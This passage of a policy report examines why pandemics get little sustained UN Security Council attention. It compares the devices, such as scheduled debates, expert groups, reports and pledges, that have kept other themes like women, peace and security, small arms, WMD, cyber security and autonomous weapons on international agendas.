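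Another Ebola emergency in 2026 showed how that works in practice. WHO's *Ongoing outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* gives 17 May as the date the organisation declared an international emergency over an outbreak in Ituri, a province in the country's north-east. The virus was the rare Bundibugyo species, which has no approved vaccine or treatment.

The Council already had a briefing on DR Congo scheduled for June. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) suggested that members could use the 2018 resolution as a guide and ask the WHO to brief them. At a meeting on Central Africa the same month, British diplomat Archie Young made Ebola the first of his four points and climate security the second (*The UK is deeply concerned about the Ebola outbreak in eastern DRC*). When the Council met on DR Congo again on 29 September, ambassadors were likely to raise Ebola,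 ceasefire monitoring and tensions with Rwanda, among other subjects, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

An outbreak in DR Congo gets regular attention because the Council must renew the mandate of the country's peacekeeping mission each December. An outbreak of the same virus in a peaceful country would not come up for discussion on a regular schedule.

### Panic and neglect

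Jim Yong Kim, president of the World Bank from 2012 to 2019, helped to popularise the phrase "panic and neglect" for how governments fund protection against epidemics. Their spending follows the issue-attention cycle, rising sharply during an outbreak and dwindling afterwards.

The United States provides some of the clearest figures. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million in 2002 to prepare for emergencies. By 2020 the annual sum had fallen to about $675 million, roughly half the 2002 amount after inflation. In December 2014 Congress approved about $5.4 billion to fight Ebola at home and abroad. In early 2018, with that money running out, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention planned to cut back its epidemic prevention work in 39 of 49 countries.

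International aid shows a similar gap between preparing and responding. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated that donors spent about $374 million on pandemic preparedness in 2019, less than 1 per cent of all health aid. In 2020 they spent about $13.7 billion on Covid-19, about 37 times as much.

This comparison can mislead, because any government will spend more on responding to an emergency than on preparing for one. A better test is whether preparedness spending settles at a higher level after each outbreak, as Peters and Hogwood found for activity in US government agencies. Funding for the American grants did not settle at a higher level.

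Neglect can also set in while people are still dying. By 27 August 2026, DR Congo had recorded more than 5,600 Ebola cases and 2,700 deaths, and there were about 500 new cases a week. Donors had provided only 48 per cent of the money needed for the humanitarian response. Global Issues' *UN chief condemns “indifference” as Ebola cases mount in DR Congo* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General spoke of a "virus of indifference". By 17 November there were more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, making the outbreak the second-worst Ebola outbreak on record (WHO, 2026).

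### Bodies meant to break the cycle

Governments and international organisations have created several bodies to maintain attention and funding between outbreaks. Most were set up in the aftermath of Ebola in 2014 or Covid-19, when interest was high, as Downs would have expected.

The WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, a panel of senior politicians and health experts who report publicly on how well prepared the world is. In its first report, in September 2019, the board warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. The first cases of Covid-19 appeared about three months later.

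The warning was very well timed but still came too late to make any difference. In Kingdon's terms, the board adds to the problem stream, because it regularly gives officials evidence of a danger they would prefer to forget. It has no money to distribute and no power over governments, so someone else has to act on what it publishes.

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which sold "pandemic bonds" to investors. The investors earned interest but lost part of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. These were so strict that the bonds paid out nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in DR Congo in 2018. They paid out about $196 million for Covid-19 in April 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world. The Bank did not renew the scheme.

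The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, instead gives grants to poorer countries for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff before an outbreak happens. It awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed about $10 billion a year more in international funding. One round a year of the same average size would cover about 4 per cent of that. The fund relies on voluntary contributions and has to go back to donors when the money runs down, which would be hardest after a long period without a major outbreak.

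The UN General Assembly has tried to hold governments' attention on pandemics by scheduling a follow-up meeting in advance. At its first high-level meeting on pandemic prevention, in September 2023, governments agreed to meet again in 2026. They met as planned on 25 September 2026, although wars and artificial intelligence had by then "seized attention", according to the Associated Press report *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (Peltz, 2026). Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, told the meeting that it was sometimes "easier to pretend that it never happened".

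The governments could not agree on the declaration they had prepared. United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026) sets out the July draft, in which leaders were to declare that the world was "still insufficiently prepared". The draft would have passed by consensus, but the United States and a few other countries objected. The Assembly adopted it by vote on 12 October, with 153 in favour, two abstentions, and Argentina, Israel and the United States against (Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026)).

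The date forced governments back to the subject when few would have chosen to discuss it, which supports Kingdon's view of scheduled windows. But a fixed date does not guarantee progress. The resulting text was non-binding and had less agreement behind it than the 2023 text, which the Assembly adopted without a vote.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is the most ambitious attempt to break the cycle. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted it on 20 May 2025 after more than three years of negotiations. It will be legally binding on the countries that ratify it.

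Those countries will have to prepare national plans, strengthen their surveillance of diseases in people and animals, protect health workers and help spread vaccine and medicine production across more regions. Many of the duties carry qualifications, such as "as appropriate" or "in accordance with national law", which leave governments considerable discretion. The Agreement gives the WHO no power to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

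The conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the countries that have joined the Agreement, is the important part for keeping pandemics on the agenda. It would have a full standing mandate, because it must first meet within a year of the Agreement taking effect and must review how the Agreement is working every five years.

None of this has started. Governments left the hardest question, "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", to an annex, and the Agreement cannot open for signature until they finish the annex. So in late 2026 no country had been able to sign or ratify the Agreement.

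The annex would set up a system for countries to quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous viruses. In return, companies using the system would share what they made with this material. The Agreement already says that, in a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO as they produced it, at least half of that as a donation.

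The dispute goes back to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines it could not afford. The WHO's members settled it in 2011 with a separate arrangement for influenza. The dispute resumed over other diseases during Covid-19, when rich countries bought most of the first vaccines.

The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and genetic databases should take part. Ramakrishnan, who writes for Third World Network, a group that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, found delegates on both sides fairly patient. Several saw no reason to rush.

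Anne-Claire Amprou, a French ambassador who co-chaired the talks on the Agreement, was more worried. She said in an interview that a negotiation that lasts too long loses the diplomats and health experts who were there at the beginning (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November she returned to help lead the talks on the annex (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

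The next two weeks of talks went better. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access to pathogens and sharing the benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now aim to submit the annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

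Even if they succeed, the Agreement will take effect only 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. The WHO's only earlier treaty of this kind, on tobacco, needed 40 ratifications and took effect 21 months after adoption. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029 and the conference of the parties would first meet by early 2030, ten years after the WHO declared the Covid-19 emergency.

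The same governments finished another reform much sooner. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The changes needed no ratification, because an amendment to the Regulations applies to every member that does not reject it in time. The United States rejected the changes, but this did not delay them for other members. Loss of interest therefore delays a treaty, which governments must ratify, but not amendments of this kind.

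### Why pandemics found no regular sponsors

Climate change has had several willing sponsors on the Council in succession, while pandemics have had only Holbrooke, Gabon, and the United Kingdom for about a year. There are several possible explanations, but none fits all the evidence.

The obvious explanation is that health already has the WHO, whose members meet every May. But climate change has the UNFCCC, and that did not stop supporters from taking it to the Council. The WHO may still have mattered indirectly, by occupying the available experts. Lia Tadesse Gebremedhin, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalled in the same interview as Amprou that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the Pandemic Agreement talks, while African countries might have one or two. Governments with so few specialists could not easily have run a second campaign in New York.

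Opposition from the permanent members cannot be the reason, since they voted for all six resolutions, whereas a climate resolution was vetoed. Easy agreement could conceivably have done some harm. Supporters of the climate theme built their informal arrangements partly because they could not get a resolution, while supporters of action on pandemics got theirs and may have felt that the job was done. But the Council's first resolution on women, peace and security, in 2000, was also unanimous, and that theme still gained an expert group later.

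Another possibility is that climate change keeps harming the same countries, while pandemics move from one to another. Small islands and the countries of the Sahel expect to suffer every year, so they have a lasting reason to organise. An epidemic hits Liberia in one decade and Brazil in the next, and each government's interest fades as its own cases fall. AIDS does not fit this explanation well. South Africa has more people living with HIV than any other country, yet it served three terms on the Council between 2007 and 2020 without making AIDS the subject of any of its presidencies. Better treatment had made the disease less deadly by the later terms, which may partly explain this.

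The Council's powers also suit an emergency better than the years before one. It can demand a ceasefire or the protection of health workers, but it cannot run a laboratory or develop a vaccine. This is probably the best reason for leaving most preparedness work to others, but it does not explain why the Council lacks even a small expert group on pandemics like the one on climate.

The Council had an unusually good opportunity to discuss pandemic preparedness in 2026. DR Congo and Liberia, which have both had severe Ebola epidemics, joined in January, and DR Congo held the presidency in July, two months into a new outbreak. It planned its debate that month on natural resources. That was a reasonable choice for a government fighting rebels who profit from its minerals, and Ebola was already coming up in the Council's meetings on the country. But if a government in that position does not use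 its presidency to ask how the world should prepare for the next outbreak, it is hard to think of one that would do so unprompted.

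## Which devices have kept other themes before the Council?

Pandemics reach the Security Council when people are already dying or when an ambassador takes a particular interest. The Council discusses some other themes every year, whoever holds the presidency. Russia has long resisted wording on women's rights in the Council's texts, but the Council still held its yearly debate on women, peace and security when Russia was president in October 2025.

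Four long-running themes help explain the difference: women, peace and security; the protection of civilians; small arms; and the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state groups such as terrorists. Each has its own item on the formal agenda. The Council has paid fairly steady attention to three of them but largely ignored small arms for about five years, so an agenda item alone is not enough to keep its attention.

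### Women, peace and security: a report and a debate every October

The Council adopted resolution 1325 on 31 October 2000. It called for peace agreements that take account of women's needs, and for the protection of women and girls from sexual and other violence in war. Members of the NGO Working Group on Women, Peace and Security, a coalition of campaigning organisations, were among those who pressed for the resolution, as the coalition's director recalled in *Statement by Kaavya Asoka at the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2026).

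Since then the theme has followed a yearly routine. UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, leads the preparation of a report that the Secretary-General presents to the Council every October, according to UN Women's *Women, peace, and security in the work of the UN Security Council*. The report gives governments new figures to discuss, and because everyone expects a debate that month, nobody has to persuade the Council's president to hold one.

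Secretary-General António Guterres said at the Council's debate on women, peace and security on 27 October 2026 that women made up 5 per cent of negotiators in 57 peace processes in 2025 (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for efforts to carry forward women, peace and security*, 2026). The figure for 2024 was 7 per cent. Regular debates have kept the subject before ambassadors for more than two decades, but they have not brought many women into peace negotiations.

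A yearly debate also has little effect on what the Council does in the other eleven months. A UN panel that reviewed peace operations in 2015 found that members applied the theme inconsistently during the rest of the year, including when they drafted and renewed missions' mandates. In resolution 2242, adopted that October, the Council therefore agreed to convene an informal expert group. Its first co-chairs were the ambassadors of Spain and the United Kingdom, and they described the group's working methods in a letter (Oyarzun and Rycroft (2016), *Letter dated 22 December 2016 from the Permanent Representatives of Spain*):

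1. At the start of each year, the co-chairs and the United Kingdom, which is the penholder on the theme, choose which countries to discuss, preferably four to six.
2. Two to four weeks before a meeting, the co-chairs write to the most senior UN officials in the country and ask them to brief the group.
3. UN Women sends members a background paper and recommendations at least two working days ahead.
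4. The officials brief the diplomats and answer their questions. The co-chairs ask them to name a few concrete goals on which they can report back.
5. UN Women writes a summary, which the co-chairs publish as an official Council document.
6. The group returns to the country about six months later.

The meetings bring together diplomats who specialise in the theme and those who specialise in the country. A diplomat who covers South Sudan may never attend the October debate, but has good reason to attend a briefing by the head of the UN mission there.

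The group has met up to nine times a year, according to UN Women's *The Security Council's Informal Expert Group on Women, Peace and Security* (2026). UN Women calculates that 64 per cent of the Council's decisions from 2016 to 2024 mentioned women or gender, compared with 37 per cent from 2000 to 2015, and thinks the group probably contributed to the rise. The comparison is weak evidence because the earlier average includes the years just after resolution 1325, when the theme was new, so the share may already have been well above 37 per cent by 2015. UN Women also runs the group's secretariat, so it has an interest in the group's success.

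The expert group is informal by design. The Council's formal subsidiary bodies include all fifteen members and work by consensus, but this group can meet without the members who oppose it. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit*, an article on the Council's procedures, records that Russia voted for resolution 2242 but said it saw no need for an informal expert group.

Because the group is informal, though, nobody has to tell the Council what became of its recommendations. In 2019 South Africa proposed that the co-chairs report each year on progress in carrying them out, but dropped the proposal from the draft when China and Russia would not accept it.

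### The Shared Commitments: promises that pass between presidents

By 2020, asking for new resolutions had become risky for the theme's supporters. Security Council Report's *Golden Threads and Persisting Challenges* (2022) describes disputes such as one in 2019, when the United States threatened to veto a resolution on sexual violence in war if it mentioned sexual and reproductive health. Supporters dropped the wording, but China and Russia still abstained.

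In October 2020 Russia proposed a resolution to mark twenty years since resolution 1325. It failed, with five votes in favour and ten abstentions. Several of the members that abstained said the draft mostly repeated old wording. By then many supporters preferred no new text to a weaker one. Kenya, Albania and Gabon each considered proposing a text during their presidencies in 2021 and 2022, but dropped the idea. The Council has adopted ten resolutions on the theme, but none since 2019.

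Ireland, Kenya and Mexico, all elected members, jointly promised to make women, peace and security "a top priority" of their consecutive Council presidencies in September, October and November 2021. They would invite more women from civil society to speak to the Council, ask UN officials to cover the effects on women in their briefings, and raise the subject at signature events on other topics. Eight more members had signed a similar statement by September 2022.

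These Shared Commitments suit a country that serves for two years and presides for a month or two. A president can carry out most of them alone, without a vote. Each new signatory also gets a ready-made list of tasks. Supporters of climate change as a Council theme later copied both the expert group and the pledges.

The number of women from civil society who spoke to the Council rose quickly. Signatories held the presidency in ten of the thirteen months from September 2021 to September 2022 and brought in 78 speakers, nearly eight for each month they presided. In all of 2019, the Council had heard 41, fewer than four a month. But Ireland, Albania and Norway brought in 40 of the 78.

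Security Council Report called the follow-through "uneven". Signatories did best on the promise that outsiders could most easily check by counting. Most signatories had no system for acting on what the speakers recommended, and only some regularly asked UN officials for analysis of how a conflict affected women. Some signature events mentioned the theme only in passing.

In *Women civil society at the UN Security Council*, the NGO Working Group counted 31 briefings by women from civil society in 2025, down from 55 the year before, and attributes the drop partly to American travel restrictions. Signatories presided for eight months of 2025 and hosted 87 per cent of the briefings, or more than three a month, compared with one a month under Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. However, governments that already cared about the subject were more likely to sign, so the promise may explain only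 part of the gap.

The United States signed the commitments in 2023 and withdrew in December 2025. It now regularly asks members to delete the word "gender" from Council texts or replace it with something narrower. Security Council Report's *Women, Peace and Security* (2026) lists the effects on several missions. In January 2026, for example, the Council renewed the mandate of the UN office in Haiti without the passage that had made gender equality a concern in all its work.

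Supporters still have some leverage. When the United States drafted the renewal of the mission in South Sudan, it deleted references to advisers who work on protecting women, then restored them when it seemed that abstentions might leave the resolution short of nine votes. Seven abstentions are enough to defeat a resolution. In June 2026 eight Council members belonged to the Shared Commitments, one too few to adopt a resolution by themselves but enough to block a mandate they disliked, if they were willing to put the mission at risk.

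### Protection of civilians: advice before each renewal

The Council first took up the protection of civilians as a theme in 1999, after the wars in Bosnia and Rwanda. The Secretary-General suggested an expert group on the subject in a 2007 report. The United Kingdom, which leads on the theme, convened the group's first meeting in January 2009. No resolution or statement created the group.

Security Council Report's *Protection of Civilians* (2009) describes how meetings on protecting civilians first worked. The United Kingdom called a meeting when the mandate of a mission that protects civilians was about to expire. The UN's humanitarian office described the main dangers to civilians in that country and suggested wording for the new mandate. It took the wording from an aide-mémoire, a reference document that sets out protection issues alongside sentences the Council has accepted in earlier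 texts. Diplomats could then bring those sentences to the negotiations.

The group first met about Côte d'Ivoire, shortly before the Council renewed the UN mission there on 27 January. It met again before the renewals for Afghanistan in March and Sudan in April.

The method makes agreement easier, which, by Baumgartner and Jones's account, should produce steadier attention. Members find it harder to object to a sentence they have accepted before, and they receive the advice just when they have to write something. China attended none of the early meetings and did not favour a working group on the subject, but it could not prevent the others from meeting. Russia took part constructively.

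By October 2010 the group had met 17 times and had begun to consider missions that the UN authorised but did not run, such as the African Union's force in Somalia. Security Council Report's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2010) found that the Council included protection wording in most relevant country decisions in 2009, and that the wording was clearer than in 2008. It judged that the group seemed to be helping. The Council had also updated the aide-mémoire in January 2009 and adopted a new resolution on the theme that November, so the improvement had several possible causes.

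The group met only about existing missions. Sri Lanka had no UN mission, and so no mandate to renew, which meant the group had no occasion to discuss it in early 2009, when the army's final offensive against the Tamil Tigers was killing large numbers of civilians. The United Kingdom had chosen this narrow scope to avoid quarrels while the group was new. A slow-building technological risk has no mission of its own either, so people who want the Council to address it could use this method only by attaching the risk to missions that exist for other reasons.

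The protection of civilians also has organised support outside the Council. Switzerland leads a Group of Friends on the theme, whose member governments coordinate their positions and make joint statements in debates. It had led the group for years before it first sat on the Council in 2023. Elected members leave the Council after two years, but the United Kingdom and OCHA stay involved, so people who know the subject are still there when the membership changes. The Secretary-General's report and an open debate on it now take place every May.

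### Small arms: an item, a report and five quiet years

Small arms are weapons that one person can carry, such as rifles and pistols. The Council took them up as a theme in 1999 and had adopted six presidential statements on them by 2007. Argentina proposed a resolution in 2006, but the United States opposed it, arguing that the subject belonged in the General Assembly.

In June 2007 the Council asked the Secretary-General to report on small arms every two years, starting in 2008. Small arms thus had their own agenda item and a reporting requirement, which technology still lacks. Yet Security Council Report's *Small Arms* (2015) describes the subject as largely absent from the Council's agenda between 2008 and 2013. The report due in 2010 came out in April 2011, and the Council heard a briefing on it in a closed meeting but did not debate it.

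Australia, an elected member, ended the quiet period in September 2013 with resolution 2117, the Council's first on the theme. The resolution drew on wording from the old presidential statements. Five months earlier, the General Assembly had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. The episode resembles one of Kingdon's policy windows, because an event elsewhere had raised interest, a text was easy to assemble, and a government was ready to use both.

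Russia abstained in 2013 because the resolution left out its amendment against supplying small arms to non-state groups. In 2015 Lithuania proposed a second resolution, and six members abstained, mostly over the same omission. It passed with nine votes, the minimum needed.

In the quiet years, when the Council held few thematic meetings on small arms, it still dealt with them in particular wars by imposing and reviewing arms embargoes. By May 2015 it had 13 embargoes in force. Four UN peacekeeping missions, and the joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur, had instructions to help monitor them. The UN mission in the Central African Republic also had to help collect and destroy weapons. However, an embargo covers one country at a time and gives members no occasion to ask where weapons come from in general.

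The same reporting duty has worked better since 2021 because elected members have used it. Kenya held a briefing on that year's report during its presidency, and Ecuador and Sierra Leone held open debates that covered the reports of 2023 and 2025. In December 2021, Mexico also obtained a resolution on breaches of arms embargoes, on which China, India and Russia abstained. Security Council Report's *Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2025) notes that Russia, like the United States in 2006, considers the General Assembly the best place for the subject. The reporting duty gives a Council president fresh material and a reason for a meeting, but the president must still be willing to hold one.

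### Weapons of mass destruction: permanent duties and a temporary committee

Of the four themes, this one is closest to a slow-building technological risk, because the Council was trying to prevent a catastrophe that had not happened. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led much of Pakistan's nuclear weapons work, admitted to passing nuclear technology to other countries. Officials worried that a similar network might supply terrorists.

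Two months later, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. Governments must not help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against it, and control the relevant materials and exports. The Council asked every government to report within six months on what it had done to comply. Some governments complained that fifteen countries were making law for all the others.

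These duties have no expiry date, but the committee that checks on them has a limited term. It consists of all the Council's members, and the Council first created it for no more than two years.

| Decision | Committee's mandate |
|---|---|
| April 2004 | Two years |
| April 2006 | Two years |
| April 2008 | Three years |
| April 2011 | Ten years |
| April 2021 | Ten months |
| February 2022 | Nine months |
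| November 2022 | Ten years, to November 2032 |

The Council made the two short extensions because the Covid-19 pandemic had delayed a review that members wanted to finish first. The last renewal came nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Council members agreed on very little.

Kingdon's theory and the friction account lead to opposite advice about mandates that expire. Here the deadlines did no harm, and members twice used them to give the committee a ten-year mandate. This fits Kingdon's argument better, but agreement was unusually easy because all five permanent members wanted to keep such weapons away from terrorists. By contrast, once the United States turned against the wording on gender in mission mandates, each renewal became a chance to weaken it. An expiry date seems safe for a theme that no permanent member wants to end, but much less safe if the country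 that drafts the text wants to end it.

A group of experts does most of the committee's daily work. They study governments' reports, record which laws each country has and lacks, and match requests for help with countries that offer it. More than 180 governments have submitted at least one report. The group has nine positions, but committee members must agree on appointments, and it has sometimes worked with several positions vacant.

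The committee was also exposed to the 2026 dispute over chairs, while the climate group was not. A formal committee has a stronger claim on governments and the UN budget than an informal group, but it is easier to obstruct from within.

The committee's next fixed deadline is December 2027, before which it must hold a full review of how governments are carrying out the resolution, with consultations open to all UN members. If the review goes badly, the committee will still have five years left. Members will have to discuss the subject in 2027, but they don't have to agree on anything new.

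### What the lasting themes have in common

| Feature | Women, peace and security | Protection of civilians | Small arms | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated event | Debate every October | Debate every May | None | Review before December 2027 |
| Reports | Yearly | Yearly | Every two years | From governments, and from the committee |
| Staff | UN Women | OCHA | UN disarmament office | Group of experts |
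| Body that meets between debates | Expert group | Expert group | None | Committee |
| Link to renewals | Mission mandates | Mission mandates | Arms embargoes | The committee's own mandate |
| Campaigners | Many | Many | Many, mostly at the General Assembly | Few |
| Lasting sponsor among the permanent members | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | None | United States |

Small arms had reports, staff and campaigners, but still lost the Council's attention for five years. Those features may help, but they were not enough. Campaigners do not seem necessary either, since the committee on weapons of mass destruction has lasted more than twenty years with few of them. Many small arms campaigners were busy with the Arms Trade Treaty, which governments were negotiating in the General Assembly, so the number of campaigners may matter less than where they direct their efforts.

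All the steadier themes had a dated event and a body that met between debates, and small arms had neither. Small arms also had no permanent member as a sponsor. The United Kingdom convened the group on civilians and was the first co-chair of the one on women, peace and security, while the United States drove resolution 1540. The sponsors of small arms were all elected members, who left after two years. The devices may have worked mainly because a government with a permanent seat kept using them. The Shared Commitments are the main attempt by elected members to make up for not having permanent seats. They have lasted since 2021, and 26 current and former Council members have signed them at some point.

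Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The table has seven features, which would allow 128 combinations even if each were simply present or absent. Three of the four themes are also well known because they lasted, while themes that a president raised once and that were then forgotten are missing from the table. Some of those may also have had a report or a keen sponsor.

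Attention may also lead to these devices, because governments create expert groups and reports for subjects they already care about. Pandemics fit the pattern, since they had six resolutions, none of these devices and little attention between outbreaks. But there may have been no expert group because too few governments wanted one.

Changes within a single theme are better evidence, because the subject stays the same. The October debate took place in 2025 even though the Council's president did not want to promote it, which suggests a settled date can be enough to secure a meeting. Small arms had the same agenda item and reporting duty before and after 2013. The difference was that elected members began to use them. The evidence for expert groups is less clear, because in both cases the Council was adopting other measures on the theme at about the same time.

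In March 2026 Security Council Report recommended an expert group and voluntary commitments for technology, modelled on those for other themes. To better test whether these would work, a researcher could take every theme that Council presidents have introduced since the 1990s, including the forgotten ones, record which devices each had in its first few years, and count its meetings a decade later. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be slow because meetings under the umbrella item are hard to sort by theme.

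## What has kept technical risks on agendas outside the Council?

The Security Council discusses new technology when a member decides to raise it. Elsewhere, governments have regularly discussed cyber security since 1998, autonomous weapons since 2014 and the ozone layer since 1989, under many successive chairs with different priorities.

The results vary widely. The ozone treaty has almost ended production of the chemicals that did most of the damage. The cyber talks have produced voluntary rules and a directory of officials to contact in an emergency. Governments in the talks on autonomous weapons decided only in November 2026 to start drafting an agreement. A broader item on science, technology and security has been on the General Assembly's agenda since 1988, but governments have never opened talks on it.

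### Cyber security: a new group after each failure

For five years, Russia's 1998 agenda item on information security produced little more than reports of governments' views. The Assembly then asked for a group of governmental experts, a small committee of officials who study a subject and issue a report only if they all agree on it. Fifteen experts met in 2004 and 2005 but could not agree on a report.

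In December 2005 the Assembly asked for a second group, to start work in 2009, with only the United States voting against. In spring 2007, during a quarrel between Estonia and Russia over a Soviet war memorial, attacks disrupted the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries for about three weeks. The second group therefore had a well-known case to discuss, and in 2010 it agreed on a short report. The attacks raised interest, but the Assembly had set the date of the talks more than a year earlier.

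The next two groups agreed on more. In 2013 the experts accepted that international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 they wrote eleven voluntary norms. Under these, a state should not break international law by deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid. It should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for unlawful cyber operations, and it should respond when a country whose infrastructure is under attack asks for help.

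The fifth group failed in 2017. Its members disagreed about how international law applies, and Cuba argued that references to self-defence and the laws of war would make cyberspace a legitimate place to fight.

Rivalry between the United States and Russia then restarted the process. In December 2018 the Assembly adopted a resolution from each of them. The American resolution set up a sixth expert group with limited membership, and the Russian one created a working group that any UN member could join. The groups had broadly similar tasks, according to Security Council Report, so the UN ran two overlapping sets of talks for two years. This was wasteful, but neither government wanted to let the other lead the talks alone, and the failure of 2017 led to more meetings. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021. By then the Assembly had already created the next working group, for 2021 to 2025.

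The voting rules explain much of this persistence. The groups adopt their reports by consensus, so one government can block an outcome. But the Assembly can create a new group by majority vote, so a failed negotiation delayed work on the subject by a few years rather than ending it.

The last working group, which Singapore chaired, agreed to set up the contact directory so that governments can reach one another during a serious cyber incident. By January 2026, 121 states had named a contact, about 63 per cent of the UN's members. The group's final report, adopted in July 2025, acknowledged the security risks from ransomware, AI and quantum computing, among others. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* calls the report watered-down, but the report did recommend a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

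### The Global Mechanism's first year

UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the Global Mechanism as a permanent mandate open to all states. It works in five-year cycles, each ending in a review conference.

The mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting from 20 to 24 July, chaired by El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López. On the first day governments adopted an agenda for the July and 2027 meetings, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. López chose Australia and Egypt to lead a group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead one on helping countries protect it. In November she sent governments questions to prepare for the groups' work.

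Most of the disagreement was over procedure. Nicaragua and Venezuela thought the whole membership should choose the groups' leaders. Some governments used their right to object to certain organisations taking part, and Canada, Italy and Norway raised this at the meeting.

Governments also still disagree about what the talks are for. Several Western governments were most worried about ransomware, state-backed hackers and commercial spyware. According to *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), an account of the July meeting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia sees the greatest danger as the use of technology to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs. Governments that share this view often speak of "information security", which covers what people read and watch online as well as the safety of computers. The two sides have argued about this since 1998, and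 a permanent forum mainly ensures that the argument will continue in one place.

It is uncertain whether all this has made countries safer. The norms are voluntary, and investigators often struggle to prove who ordered an attack. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) recommends cyber policy as a model for dealing with AI, but lists slow results and weak enforcement among cyber policy's problems. Governments took 27 years to get from the first resolution to a permanent forum.

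### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of consensus

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following year. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes two more such meetings and the creation of a group of governmental experts in 2016. Unlike the early cyber groups, this one is open to every party. Its mandate has always been temporary, so any party could have ended the talks by refusing to renew it.

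| Decision | What the parties agreed to do | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Discuss the subject at an expert meeting | One meeting, repeated in 2015 and 2016 |
| December 2016 | Set up a group of governmental experts | Renewed every year or two |
| November 2023 | Formulate elements of an "instrument", binding or not | Three years |
| November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument | Two years |

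Interest among the parties was sometimes very low. The group could not hold its first session, planned for August 2017, because several governments had not paid their contributions to the convention. The parties cut their November 2025 annual meeting from three days to one, and it lasted only 31 minutes, with no general speeches (Varella, 2025, *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*). They were also struggling to find someone to preside over their 2026 conference, probably because a few governments had spent earlier meetings raising procedural objections. But at the November meeting they still set dates for the conference and two more expert sessions, so the talks continued.

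The 2023 mandate was the first to last three years. The Netherlands chaired the group, and its government's briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, credits the longer term with allowing the group to concentrate on a concrete result. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced a single draft in 2024, which delegations revised line by line. Under a rule set out in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), there was no consensus on any part of the text until there was consensus on all of it. This made it safer for governments to accept a sentence provisionally, but any of them could still reopen the whole text at the end.

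The mandate's expiry in 2026 helped the chair press delegations to finish the text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that he wanted it done before then and urged them not to bring in new ideas.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The parties now agree on a description of the weapons. They also agree that humans must exercise enough control and judgement to comply with the laws of war, and that states should take steps to limit risks throughout a weapon's life.

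The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows that the group gave up parts of its report to reach unanimity. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been cut. Russia's delegate welcomed the report and wanted the group to continue, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

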